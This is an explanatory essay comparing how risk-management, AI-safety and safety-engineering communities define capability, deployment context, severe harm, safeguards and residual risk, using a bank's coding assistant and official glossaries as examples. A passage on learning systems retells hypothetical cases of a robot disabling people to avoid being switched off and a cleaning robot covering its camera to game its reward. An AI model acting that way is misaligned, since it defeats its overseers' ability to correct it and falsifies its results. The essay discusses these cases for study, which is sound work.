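# Building a shared vocabulary for AI risk: capability, deployment context, severe harm, safeguards and residual risk

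## The five concepts and the three communities that use them

AI risk assessment means judging what damage an AI system could do, how likely that damage is, and whether people should use the system anyway. Five concepts recur in it. Capability is what the system can do. Deployment context is the setting in which people use it. Severe harm is damage above some stated level. Safeguards are measures that make damage less likely or less serious, and residual risk is the risk that remains once they are in place. Nearly all assessors use these terms or close equivalents, but with different meanings, and some leave out one or two.

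Coleman, Baldridge and Demanuele note in *The terminology of AI regulation* that neither research nor regulation defines "AI safety" consistently. The Institute for Law & AI found in *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* that debates within and between the communities concerned with advanced AI often lack clarity over key terms. Much of the confusion is easier to follow when the reader knows who is using a term and what they have to decide.

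### Who assesses what

Enterprise governance is the set of policies, risk registers (lists of risks, each with an owner and a plan), controls and audits by which an organisation manages the AI it buys, builds or uses. The people who do this work are risk and compliance officers, in-house lawyers, security staff and internal auditors, along with the executives who sign it off. They decide whether to approve a particular use of AI, and on what conditions. The US Treasury announced a framework of this kind for finance in *Treasury Releases Two New Resources to Guide AI Use*. In *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework*, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler counts 230 control objectives in it, on subjects from data and model validation to outside suppliers and consumer protection. Many of these objectives have a named owner and evidence that an auditor can inspect.

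These people examine the organisation's use of AI, in which any one model is only one component. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, distinguishes this continuous management of all an organisation's risks from the assessment of a single system, which is one part of it. They are concerned first with the organisation's own losses, including money, fines, interrupted service and damage to its reputation, but also with customers' losses, partly because supervisors insist on it. Priorities also vary by industry. *AI assurance taxonomies*, a DG Cities study hosted by the UK government, found that leaders in connected and automated vehicles regularly put safety near the top of their priorities, while other industries had other concerns.

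The AI safety community began with a different concern, which Francis Rhys Ward described in the University of York's *A tale of two research communities* (2020) as the consequences of AI that outperforms humans. Ward described a young field, with researchers at the developers DeepMind and OpenAI and at a handful of institutes. It now also includes government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. The decision at stake is usually whether a developer should release a model or continue building it, and with which safeguards. Under OpenAI's rule for models that reach the level it calls High capability, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the company must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk of severe harm before it deploys such a model.

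This community studies the model, often before anyone knows who will use it or for what. It considers losses to the public, including people who never used the product, but tends to count them only when they are very large. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) cites one influential proposal that sets the threshold at "billions of dollars in damages or thousands of deaths". Other researchers in the community include a wider range of harms, so there is no agreed threshold.

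Assurance engineers and auditors produce and check evidence that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Their methods come from aerospace, nuclear power, cars and chemical plants. Ward summed up the usual procedure as setting safety requirements for a system, then generating evidence that it meets them. The result is often a safety case, which combines the evidence with a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting, and someone then has to judge whether that argument is sound.

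Assurance engineers assess the whole system in its surroundings, including the people and procedures around the software. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) makes its main claim only for a system "operating within its defined scope". Assurance engineers count injury to anyone the system can reach and damage to property and the environment as losses, and a single death is enough to matter. Feakins and colleagues add that engineers increasingly count some psychological harm.

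The three communities overlap. One person can work in two of them at once, and some researchers treat AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, a view that *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) calls the Engineering Conception.

### From capability to accepted risk

Suppose a bank wants to give its programmers an AI model as an internal coding assistant, and the model can also find security flaws in software and write exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to break in. Such a model is plausible. *When machines attack* (Yong, 2026), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, describes frontier models that find critical flaws and develop effective exploits on their own, and notes that the same abilities help defenders find flaws sooner. Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors in the second quarter of 2026 to fix flaws that Anthropic's Mythos and other models had found in its software,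 according to Cybernews (*Bank of America hires 1,000 contractors to fix flaws found by Mythos*).

| Term | Plain meaning | In the bank's case |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | What a model can do, and how well, under stated test conditions | It finds flaws in unfamiliar code and writes working exploits |
| Deployment context | Who can use the system, for what, with which tools and permissions, in what surroundings | The bank's programmers use it to write and review code, and it can read the payment system's source code |
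| Hazard | A potential source of harm | A tool that writes exploits sits within reach of the payment system's code |
| Harm | Damage to people, property, the environment or society | Thieves empty customers' accounts |
| Severe harm | Harm above a stated level | The same attack stops payments at many banks |
| Risk | The probability of a harm combined with its severity | How likely such a theft is, and how much it would cost |
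| Safeguard | A measure that lowers the probability or the severity | Access by job role, activity logs, an isolated test machine |
| Residual risk | The risk that remains after safeguards are counted | A programmer with the right role can still misuse the tool |

The terms form a chain. A capability can cause harm only when a deployment context gives it something to act on. If the same model had no access to the bank's code and worked on textbook exercises, it would be just as capable but would pose hardly any risk to the bank. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that risks arise from a model's interactions with people, organisations and other technology as well as from the model itself.

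Capability and context together create a hazard. Some event then has to turn the hazard into harm. For example, an intruder might steal a programmer's password and use the assistant on the payment system. Assessors estimate how probable the harm is and how bad it would be, which gives the inherent risk, or the risk before safeguards. They then subtract what the safeguards achieve to get the residual risk. In safety engineering, as Feakins and colleagues explain, a "risk owner" either accepts the residual risk or spends more on reducing it. Without a risk owner, nobody has to act on the estimate. At the bank, this person might be the head of technology.

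Even careful writers place the hazard at different points in the chain. Feakins and colleagues distinguish the hazard, a source of harm, from the hazardous event. Khlaaf defines a hazard as a condition, whereas Bengio and colleagues define it as an event or activity. When assessing the same bank, someone who follows Khlaaf would list the assistant's standing access to the payment code as a hazard, while someone who follows Bengio and colleagues would list the break-in. Bengio and colleagues' glossary also defines risk, safeguard and risk tolerance (how much risk someone is willing to take on), but it has no entry for harm or residual risk.

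Refusals also affect measured capability. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and the passages in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* show that OpenAI counts this training as a safeguard because it stops malicious users from drawing out a capability the model still has. Testers may therefore find the same model weak at writing exploits as sold, but strong with its refusals switched off. Both results are correct, so the definition of capability needs the words "under stated test conditions".

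OpenAI's list of safeguards also includes limiting access to trustworthy users. The bank would more naturally treat "staff only" as part of the deployment context. Either classification works if the bank uses only one. Its assessors would count the same measure twice if they set the inherent risk low because only staff can log in, then entered the staff-only login as a control that lowers the risk further.

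The word "control" can itself cause confusion. In enterprise governance, a control is any measure against a risk, which is roughly what AI researchers call a safeguard. Bengio and colleagues use "control" for the ability to steer or halt a system's behaviour, and they define a safeguard as a measure meant to prevent an AI system from causing harm. Offline backups don't meet that definition because they only help the bank restore its payment system sooner after an attack. Bengio and colleagues therefore discuss backups under societal resilience, whereas a bank would list them as controls in its risk register.

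### The question each community asks first

The bank's governance team would start with how the assistant would be used, asking which staff want it, for which code, under which controls, and who is accountable for the result. Cybernews, citing Reuters, reports that US regulators similarly want banks to explain what they use autonomous AI agents for, who monitors the agents' decisions, how much authority the agents have and how staff can switch them off.

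An AI safety researcher would start earlier, by asking how good the model is at finding and exploiting flaws, and whether it is good enough that the developer should add safeguards before any customer gets it. Anthropic addressed this concern with Mythos in April 2026 by giving access only to vetted organisations, including banks, according to TechRadar's *Bank of America had to hire 1,000 contractors to patch software flaws*.

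To an assurance engineer, "is it safe?" is too vague to answer. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), an article on Chinese safety terminology, gives a better version: which claim, within which system boundary, against which class of risk, and on what evidence? At the bank, the claim might be that the assistant, with read-only access on this network, does not make theft from customers' accounts unacceptably likely.

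A good answer to one of these questions can leave the others open. The developer may be right that the risk of mass damage is low, but the bank may still lose an afternoon's payments because a programmer accepted a faulty repair from the assistant. That loss matters to the bank but falls far below a threshold in the billions. Similarly, the bank may be right that its own exposure is slight, while an exploit copied from its test machine works against every other bank that runs the same software. The bank's register has no obvious line for the other banks' losses. And an assurance argument for a read-only assistant stops applying once a manager lets the assistant run commands on live systems, even if the model has not changed.

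The bank would still face risk from attackers using AI if it turned the assistant down. In late 2026 OpenAI put models with strong cyber capabilities on open sale, two weeks after restricting comparable ones to vetted security teams. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* concludes that a bank's suppliers can buy such a model, and so can anyone probing its customer portal. The bank therefore has to distinguish the risk that its own use adds from the risk that attackers pose whatever it decides. Bengio and colleagues make a similar comparison using the term "marginal risk", which means the extra risk that releasing a model creates beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose.

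### Four things called a shared vocabulary

People who call for a common language on AI risk can mean any of four products, and each one cures a different fault.

A glossary gives each term one definition. The Treasury published an AI Lexicon alongside its framework, and the bankers' association ICBA, in *Treasury releases two AI resources*, says the lexicon is meant to make communication clearer across regulatory, technical, legal and business functions. A glossary is useful and easy to produce, but it settles only the questions its writers anticipated. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, in *Terms and definitions*, describes assurance as measuring, evaluating and communicating something about a system, a process, a product, an organisation or its documentation. Under that definition, a review of the bank's paperwork counts as assurance. An engineer who expects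 evidence about a system in use would be disappointed by such a review, though the definition covers both.

A translation table lets each community keep its own words and learn which of the others' terms come closest. Feakins and colleagues supply two entries. The engineers' "hazardous event" corresponds roughly to what AI safety researchers call a "threat model", an account of how harm could come about. The "safety integrity levels" of engineering may correspond to the capability levels that developers set, but the two start from different things. Engineers derive an integrity level from a risk assessment and then work out how much risk reduction it demands, whereas a developer's level starts from what the model can do. A bank that treated them as equivalent would mistake a description of a model's abilities for an assessment of its risk.

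Two assessors can agree on what the words mean and still have different amounts in mind. Both can define risk as probability combined with severity and call the theft at the bank "occasional", while one means once a year and the other once in thirty. A common measuring scale attaches numbers or fixed descriptions to such labels. In an example from Khlaaf, "occasional" means a probability between one in a thousand and one in ten, and "critical" severity includes physical or mental injury to multiple people. The top of that probability range is still a hundred times the bottom, and assessors also need to specify whether a probability is per request, per year, or over the life of the system.

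The last product is a machine-readable concept map, which engineers often call an ontology. It records the concepts and the relations between them, such as that a particular safeguard lowers the probability of a particular event in a given deployment context, and that a particular person owns the residual risk. The bank's software could then search thousands of entries for hazards that have no safeguard, or for residual risks that nobody has accepted. It could also join the developer's published test results to the bank's risk register, provided both parties had recorded capability in the same way, including whether the tester had switched off the refusals.

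## How the older fields defined risk and what remains of it, up to 2022

Most of the terms in the bank's table predate any AI model the bank might buy. Enterprise governance teams took their terms from corporate risk management, auditing and information security, while assurance engineers took theirs from safety standards for products and industrial plants. AI safety researchers came mainly from machine learning and decision theory and brought no risk standard with them.

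### Risk to objectives and risk of harm

Organisations can use ISO 31000, a guideline from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), to manage any kind of risk, from currency losses to floods. The current edition, ISO's *Risk management* (2018), defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". An effect is any deviation from what the organisation expected, so it can be welcome or unwelcome. ISO 31000 defines only eight terms, and residual risk is not one of them. A companion vocabulary has a fuller list. It was formerly Guide 73 and has been ISO 31073 since 2022. India adopted ISO 31073 unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022). The vocabulary defines an objective as a "result to be achieved", whether in finance, health and safety or the environment.

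Safety engineers use a narrower definition. *Safety aspects* (2014), better known as Guide 51, is advice from ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) to people who write safety standards for products and systems. It defines risk as the "combination of the probability of occurrence of harm and the severity of that harm". Harm means injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment, so risk covers only bad outcomes. Safety is "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", so a safe product still carries some risk. Guide 51 advises against using "safe" and "safety" as adjectives, because buyers may take them as a guarantee. For example, it recommends "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet".

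Suppose a regulator fines the bank over its coding assistant and nobody suffers any other loss. The fine belongs in an ISO 31000 assessment because it sets back an objective, but it isn't harm under Guide 51. Guide 51 always counts an injury to a stranger as harm, whereas ISO 31000 counts it only if it affects one of the firm's objectives, such as preventing accidents or staying out of court. ISO 31073 links objectives to the needs and expectations of all relevant interested parties, and a conscientious firm will include strangers among them, but the firm still chooses its own objectives.

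The older fields also differ in who decides how much risk is too much. Under ISO 31073, an organisation compares its risks with criteria based on its own objectives, and it can also take criteria from laws and standards. In Guide 51, the tolerable level depends on "the current values of society", though in practice the committee drafting a standard has to judge what those values are. A bank's board and a standards committee can therefore both call a residual risk acceptable, but only the committee claims to be applying society's values.

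ISO and the IEC knew they had two vocabularies. ISO/IEC's *Risk management* (2002), an early edition of Guide 73, left safety to Guide 51. Guide 51 already had its own tradition by then, and its first edition took its definition of safety, "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm", from a 1986 guide. The introduction to ISO 31073 still allows a discipline to use its own terms in place of the general ones. This causes little trouble when a company's risk officer and a machine's safety engineer assess different things, but more when they assess the same AI system and report to the same board.

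Neither vocabulary has an entry for severe harm. Severity is a scale, and users decide for themselves where severe harm begins. Neither vocabulary defines capability as what a product can do, either. In ISO 31073, an organisation's capabilities are its resources and knowledge, such as capital, people and technology. Information security specialists apply the word to attackers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (SP 800-30, 2012) describes an adversary by its capabilities, intent and choice of targets. A security officer who reads "high capability" in an AI developer's report could reasonably be unsure whether it refers to the AI system or to an attacker.

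### Inherent and residual risk

In financial auditing, the harm at issue is a wrong set of accounts. *AS 1101*, a standard from the US board that oversees the auditors of public companies (PCAOB), defines "inherent risk" as the susceptibility of a statement in the accounts to a material error or fraud, before the auditor considers any related controls. Cash sales, for example, are susceptible to fraud because staff can pocket the money before anyone records it. The auditor then considers control risk, which is the risk that the company's own checks miss the problem.

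Internal auditors, who work for the organisation they examine, apply the idea to any activity. The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Glossary Comparison* (2024) defines inherent risk as the combination of risk factors that exists "in the absence of any management actions", and residual risk as the portion that remains after those actions. The institute added both terms only in 2024, although risk managers had used them for years. In the same edition, it replaced its older definition of risk, the possibility of an event that affects objectives, with wording close to ISO's.

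The auditors' baseline is partly hypothetical, because no bank operates without passwords, locks or trained staff. An assessor therefore has to decide which parts of the existing organisation to disregard. Someone who disregards only the controls written for the AI tool will get a much lower inherent risk than someone who also disregards the login system. Guide 51 has no such baseline and uses "inherently" in a different sense. Its term "inherently safe design" means removing a hazard or reducing a risk by changing the product itself, which the guide ranks first, ahead of guards and instructions for users. If the developer builds a coding assistant that can't run commands, an engineer can count that limit as a safeguard, while an auditor may treat it as part of the inherent risk.

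The definitions of residual risk look almost identical until one asks what the assessor may deduct.

| Source of the definition | Residual risk is what remains after | Can insurance lower it? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 31073 | Risk treatment | Yes, as a form of risk sharing |
| Guide 51 | Risk reduction measures | No, since it makes harm neither rarer nor milder |
| NIST's SP 800-30 | Security measures | Not on the ordinary meaning of the words |
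| Internal auditors | Management actions | Yes, if buying it counts as a management action |

ISO's definition of residual risk is the broadest. In the Bureau of Indian Standards text, risk treatment includes avoiding a risk, sharing it, keeping it by informed decision, and increasing it to pursue an opportunity, so a firm's residual risk can be higher than the risk it started with. According to the notes, residual risk can also include unidentified risks, which a risk register cannot list.

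NIST's glossary lists more than one definition of *residual risk*. The SP 800-30 wording refers to "security measures", a second to controls and countermeasures, and a third to "risk responses". A company that counts insurance as a risk response would calculate a lower residual risk under the third wording than under the others, and could cite NIST for either figure.

### One set of numbers, several residual risks

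An invented example shows how much this can matter. Software that controls a factory fails once every five years, and each failure starts a fire that does 5 million in damage. The inherent risk, measured as average yearly loss, is 5 million divided by five, or 1 million. The firm then installs an automatic shut-off that stops nine failures in ten. A fire now breaks out once every fifty years, so the residual risk is 5 million divided by fifty, or 100,000 a year.

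Of the 5 million, 3 million is damage to the factory and 2 million is damage to neighbouring houses, which the neighbours have to pay for themselves. The firm now insures its own building. The insurer pays the part of the firm's loss above 500,000, so a fire costs the firm 500,000 instead of 3 million.

| Who bears the loss | Before safeguards, per year | With the shut-off | With the shut-off and insurance |
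|---|---|---|---|
| The firm | 600,000 | 60,000 | 10,000 |
| The neighbours | 400,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| The insurer | 0 | 0 | 50,000 |
| Everyone together | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |

If the firm's objectives cover only its own money, it can report a residual risk of 10,000 a year under ISO 31073, excluding the premium, which is a fixed cost. Under Guide 51 the residual risk is still 100,000, because the insurance hasn't prevented any fire or made one smaller, and the neighbours' share is unchanged. NIST's guide would include the neighbours too, since it covers adverse effects on individuals, other organisations and the nation as well as on the organisation itself.

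If the neighbours could recover their full loss in court, the firm would have to pay the whole 5 million, and both definitions would give 100,000 before insurance. Liability law can thus make the two figures match without changing either definition. It works less well for deaths, because compensation does not undo them, and for damage larger than the firm can pay.

Insurance can also make the neighbours worse off. If the insured firm neglects the shut-off until it stops only seven failures in ten, fires come at a rate of 0.06 a year. The firm's residual risk is then 30,000, half of what it bore with a well-kept shut-off and no insurance, but the neighbours' has tripled to 120,000. An insurer has good reason to inspect the shut-off, and may do so. But a register that records only the firm's 30,000 would not show the board that the neighbours' risk had risen.

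"Nine failures in ten" can also mislead. Over fifty years the firm would expect ten fires costing 50 million in all. Suppose nine would cost 1 million each and the tenth 41 million, and the shut-off works only on the nine small ones. The remaining risk is 41 million divided by fifty, or 820,000 a year, so the shut-off stops nine failures in ten but removes only 18 per cent of the risk. Anyone concerned with severe harm needs to know which failures get through as well as how many.

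A statement of likelihood depends on its time period as well as its wording. If fires occur on average once in fifty years, the chance of at least one is about 2 per cent in a single year and about a third over twenty years. With human attackers, the yearly rate itself may change. NIST's guide describes "threat shifting", in which attackers respond to a safeguard by changing their timing, target or method. A control that stopped nine attacks in ten last year may therefore stop fewer next year.

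### Judging a system in its surroundings

In Guide 51, the probability of harm has three parts: how far people are exposed to the hazard, whether a hazardous event happens, and whether they can avoid or limit the harm. Exposure and avoidance depend heavily on the surroundings. Take an invented example of an industrial robot arm that jerks unexpectedly twice a year. In a factory, a trained worker stands within reach a tenth of the time and steps clear half the time, so the arm causes 0.1 injuries a year (2 × 0.1 × 0.5). In a workshop open to the public, someone is within reach half the time and steps clear only one time in ten, so the same arm causes 0.9 injuries a year (2 × 0.5 × 0.9). ISO/IEC say that employers can often control risk better, through training and required equipment, than anyone can at home or in a public place.

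Engineers following the guide therefore start by identifying the likely users and the intended use. They also have to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which is use the supplier did not intend but could predict from ordinary human behaviour. A supplier can't call a product safe just because its instructions forbid such misuse.

Software made it harder to ignore a system's surroundings when assessing risk. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) draws on Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of safety engineering for software-controlled systems, who argued that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. Leveson traced nearly all serious accidents involving software over two decades to flawed requirements rather than coding errors. In such cases the program meets its specification, but the specification is wrong for the situation. Leveson therefore defined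 a hazard as a system state that leads to a loss when it coincides with particular worst-case conditions in the environment.

Dobbe's example is a Tesla that crashed in Florida in May 2016 with Autopilot on, killing the driver. The car did not brake for a lorry crossing the highway. US investigators found that Tesla had not designed the system to recognise a lorry crossing its path, and that the design let drivers stop paying attention for long periods. Testing each part against its specification could have missed both problems. Dobbe suggests either making such crossings detectable or restricting the vision system to situations where its errors can't create a hazard, which would limit its deployment context.

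Safety engineers also disagree about whether to express risk as a probability. Leveson held that there may be better ways to understand and communicate it. Dobbe applies this view to AI, preferring explicit constraints on what the system must never do and fail-safe mechanisms to enforce them. For the factory, such an engineer would want to know which states allow a fire to start and what keeps the software out of them, which the figure of one fire in fifty years does not show. The probability definition in Guide 51 is the standard one, but some engineers consider it a poor guide for complex software.

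The safety case, which is largely British in origin, grew out of the same concern with whole installations. After the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, Britain introduced licensing for civil nuclear sites, and operators had to justify the safety of their plants to inspectors. In the 1980s, after accidents at chemical plants, European rules required the operators of the most hazardous ones to produce written safety reports.

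The offshore oil industry adopted the safety case after 167 people died on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea in 1988. A night shift had started a pump without knowing that a day crew had removed its safety valve for maintenance, and neighbouring platforms kept sending oil and gas towards the fire. A list of approved equipment would not have revealed either problem. Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended in 1990 that each operator make its own case that its installation was safe, and regulations of 1992 required a safety case for every installation in British waters. The operator had to identify the major hazards, evaluate the risks and show how it controlled them, and the regulator had to accept the document. The operator had to revise the case if it substantially altered the installation. AI developers later adopted the term "safety case", and safety engineers have disputed how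 developers use it.

### Accidents and goals in learning systems

AI safety research on machines that outperform people started from the goals such machines would pursue. Ward's post for the University of York gives Stuart Russell's illustration of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. The robot can't fetch coffee if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to disable anyone who tries. The fault is in the goal, as the robot is working properly and needs no malice. Ward doubts that anyone could write down everything people care about in a form that a machine can maximise.

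In 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues brought the subject closer to existing technology in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper that Ward called a seminal overview. They defined accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that results from the poor design of real AI systems, and used an office-cleaning robot as their running example. The robot might knock over a vase because going round it takes longer. It might learn to cover its own camera if its reward depends on seeing no mess. Its designers can't check every decision it makes, such as whether an object on the floor is rubbish or somebody's telephone. While learning, it might try a wet mop on an electrical socket. It might also behave in ways that are harmless in an office but dangerous in a factory.

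This classifies accidents by cause, so a designer can see whether to work on the goal, on supervision or on the learning process. A safety engineer would sort the same accidents by probability and severity, and would rate the broken vase very differently from the wet socket. Amodei and colleagues did not set a tolerable level of risk, and did not need to, because their aim was to give researchers problems to work on.

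ISO 31000 and the alignment literature (research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) both centre on objectives. ISO's definition of risk takes the organisation's objectives as given, while alignment researchers study the AI system's own objective and assume that it may be wrong. If the targets in a cleaning company's risk register measured only visible dirt, the company could meet them all while its robots learned to hide dirt.

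"Assurance" had also acquired a second meaning by 2020. Researchers at DeepMind divided technical AI safety into specification (getting the goal right), robustness (coping with disturbances) and assurance, which they defined as monitoring and controlling systems in operation. Engineers use the word more broadly, to include the work done before a system goes into use.

### Early notice of the gap, and four explanations

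Ward, who had moved from York's assurance programme to research on how AI can learn human values, urged the two communities to learn from each other. AI safety researchers could use the engineers' methods, and engineers could pay more attention to the problems that much more capable systems would bring. Ward compared the communities' aims and methods but not their definitions of risk or harm.

Dobbe was more critical. He argued that recent AI safety work, such as the 2016 paper, had concentrated on the model, its data and its reward function without fully addressing how people use the system. This is a fair description of emphasis, though the 2016 paper did consider the surroundings in its warning about moving from office to factory. Dobbe also called for a shared language that would let all levels of society take part in managing AI safety.

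In one of Dobbe's cases, Dutch authorities used a risk classification system to check childcare benefits and wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Many fell into debt and lost their homes. The system classified the risk of fraud against the state, but Dobbe argues that its designers should also have modelled what a false accusation would do to a family. Under a definition of risk that starts from the organisation's objectives, officials could leave that harm out if they saw preventing fraud as their only objective.

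The communities studied different objects, which is the most obvious explanation for the gap but can't be the whole one. A factory has a location, a workforce and often a record of past failures. None of these existed for the machines that early alignment researchers worried about, so nobody could estimate how often such a machine would fail. The difficulty remained when large language models appeared, because a general-purpose model has no single function from which an engineer can derive requirements. Dobbe called these models unsafe by design, partly for that reason. But he also found designers concentrating on the technical components of the Dutch benefits system and predictive policing tools, which were already in use for known purposes.

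Training probably contributed. People trained in machine learning learn to optimise an average score, and Dobbe observes that a single score can include many dangerous situations that nobody has listed. But Ward's career suggests that this training was not much of a barrier. Training also does not easily explain the split between ISO 31000 and Guide 51, since both came from the same standards bodies and the people drafting each could read the other.

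The intended readers, and what they are liable for, explain that split better. ISO 31000 is for managers, who answer for an organisation's results, while Guide 51 is for committees that write standards to protect the people who use a product. NIST wrote SP 800-30 under a law on the security of federal information systems, mainly for government agencies, which fits its inclusion of harm to the nation. The losses each document counts are largely those its intended readers have to answer for. North Sea operators wrote safety cases because they could not lawfully operate without them. The 2016 paper was written for other researchers and needed no regulator's acceptance.

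The evidence for this last explanation is circumstantial, since neither Ward nor Dobbe tested it, and the explanation fits the older fields better than AI safety. A developer that starts selling a general-purpose model gains customers and possible liabilities, which give it a reason to adopt the older vocabulary. But a Guide 51 assessment begins with the product's intended use, and the developer still can't name just one.

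## Official glossaries and risk catalogues, 2022 to 2024

Standards bodies and governments published several official AI glossaries between 2022 and 2024. They mostly collected or adapted existing definitions, so the old disagreement about risk carried over. The glossaries covered technical terms, such as training data and neural networks, better than the terms people need to decide whether a system is safe enough to use.

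ISO and the IEC published ISO/IEC 22989, a standard on AI concepts and terminology, in 2022. It defines an AI agent as an entity that senses its environment, responds to it and acts to achieve its goals. It takes its definition of risk from ISO 31000, which managers use, so engineers trained on Guide 51 will find a different definition from the one they learned.

### NIST's framework for managing AI risk

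A 2020 US law directed NIST to write a voluntary guide for organisations that design, build or use AI. NIST published the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* in 2023, after a formal request for information, three workshops and public comments on two drafts.

*Framing Risk*, the first chapter of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023), draws on both ISO 31000 and Guide 51. It defines risk as a composite measure of an event's probability and the size of its consequences, which can be good or bad, as in ISO 31000. For bad consequences, it combines the likelihood of the event with the magnitude of the harm, which is close to Guide 51. The harm can fall on individuals, communities, organisations, society or the environment, so an injury to someone outside the firm counts even if it doesn't affect the firm's objectives.

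NIST's framework does not prescribe a risk tolerance, the level of risk an organisation is willing to accept. Where no law or industry rule sets one, the organisation should define a reasonable one itself. Two banks could therefore produce identical assessments of the same coding assistant, reach opposite decisions on whether to approve it, and both be following the framework.

NIST defines residual risk as the risk remaining after treatment, wording it takes from ISO's Guide 73. It adds that residual risk directly affects end users and other people, and that documenting it will inform users about possible harm. But the ISO definition lets a firm count insurance as treatment. An insured factory could then report a low residual risk that doesn't reflect the risk to its neighbours, which the firm would have to report separately.

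Under the framework, if a system presents unacceptable risk, for example because "severe harms are actually occurring" or catastrophic risks are present, development and deployment should stop safely until the organisation can manage the risk. NIST does not define "severe" or "catastrophic" by a number of deaths or an amount of damage.

NIST's framework warns that a developer and its customer may measure risk differently, that the developer may not disclose its methods, and that the customer may overlook risks specific to its own use. For example, a developer might report how often its model completes a test exploit, while its customer, a bank, wants to know the yearly chance of a theft. The framework has no method for converting one figure into the other. NIST was revising the framework in August 2026.

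In its *Summary of A Common Language for Responsible AI*, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommended that the US Defense Department use the terms in NIST's draft framework for the qualities of a trustworthy system instead of writing its own. CSET made exceptions for "responsible" and "traceable", which it considered specific to the department's mission.

### A glossary that collects meanings

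NIST also produced a glossary to go with the framework. It grew from about 150 defined terms in May 2022 to 511 in March 2023 (Atherton, Schwartz and colleagues, 2023, *The Language of Trustworthy AI*). The compilers searched standards, NIST's own publications, academic papers and textbooks, then turned to journalism and websites. When they found no written definition of a term, they sometimes used the definition of a similar term.

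Atherton and colleagues allowed up to five definitions of each term, plus a legal one, and 218 of the 511 terms (43 per cent) have at least two. They did this to show readers the range of meanings in use rather than declare one of them correct. The bank's risk officer can learn from such a glossary that a developer may be using a familiar word in an unfamiliar way. But if the bank and the developer put one of these words in a contract, they still have to agree which definition they mean.

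Progress after 2023 was slow. In its later guidance on generative AI, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Risk Assessment and Mitigation in AI Compliance*, NIST promised to add terms for managing the technology's risks. At the end of July 2026, NIST's *Glossary* was still a beta spreadsheet, and NIST was still promising a final release.

### Sixty-five terms for the EU and the US

European and American officials attempted the harder task of agreeing on one definition per term. They worked through the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council, a forum for coordinating policy. In May 2023 the council's experts published the first edition of the *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence*, with 65 terms.

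The experts chose terms by asking whether each was essential to understanding a risk-based approach to AI and whether defining it would advance cooperation between the EU and the US. They then compared European and American definitions and either picked one, merged the two or wrote their own. The merged definition of "trustworthy AI" includes both the EU's requirements that such AI be lawful, ethical and robust and NIST's longer list of qualities, including security and privacy.

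Choosing one definition over another could leave out cases that the other covered. Under "attack", the European column described model inversion, in which someone queries a model to work out what was in its training data. The experts chose the American column's definition, "action targeting a learning system to cause malfunction". The EU's own example no longer fits, because someone can extract customers' details from a model without causing it to malfunction.

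The European column's entry for "safety" was the definition of accidents from the 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues. The experts instead chose an ISO wording from the American column: an AI system should not, under defined conditions, lead to a state that endangers life, health, property or the environment. This covers more of the bank's concerns, such as a thief deliberately using the coding assistant to write an exploit. The assistant may be working as designed, so the 2016 definition would not count this as an accident, but it does endanger property. To apply the phrase "under defined conditions", an assessor must also describe the deployment context.

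The EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council set aside another 41 terms as "pending", including risk, harm, risk control, deployment, misuse and incident. Legislators or other institutions were still settling the definitions, and the experts did not want to interfere. Their caution was understandable, since the EU was still negotiating its AI Act, but it left risk undefined in a list about a risk-based approach to AI.

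Capability, severe harm, safeguard and residual risk had no entries and were not among the pending terms. The experts used the word "capabilities" in other definitions, applying it to attackers under "adversarial machine learning", to AI systems under "autonomy" and to human users under "accessibility". They defined "red team" as a group that imitates an attack on an organisation's security. AI developers also use the term for people who try to make a model do dangerous things, but this definition excludes them unless their target is the organisation's own security.

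The experts invited comments in October and November 2023 and received 34 contributions. Nobody commented on 24 of the 65 terms, which the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council took as evidence of an emerging consensus. That is weak evidence, since people also ignore definitions they have no use for. The experts discarded comments on pending terms, including any on how to define risk or harm.

The second edition followed in April 2024, with 13 new terms and 24 amended ones. Some changes were clear improvements. The first edition had defined AI bias as harmful despite having a separate entry for harmful bias. The second defines bias more neutrally, as differential treatment of different groups, which removes the overlap. Other additions could confuse a bank. The second edition uses "data leakage" to mean that a model's training data contains information the model is supposed to work out for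 itself, which makes its test results look too good. A bank's security officer would normally take the phrase to mean that confidential data has got out.

Four of the new entries (AI system, training data, life cycle and deep fake) had been pending in 2023. The experts took the definitions of training data and deep fake from the AI Act, which the European Parliament had approved in March 2024. The Act also defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, but the experts did not adopt that definition.

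| Concept | NIST's framework (2023) | EU-US terminology (both editions) |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Uses the word for both AI systems and organisations | No entry |
| Deployment context | Ties risk to the "context of use" | No entry; "deployment" pending in 2023, then a phase in the life cycle |
| Severe harm | A reason to stop, with no stated level | No entry; "harm" pending in 2023 |
| Safeguard | Uses both "controls" and "safeguards" | No entry; "risk control" pending in 2023 |
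| Residual risk | Risk remaining after treatment | No entry; "risk" pending in 2023 |

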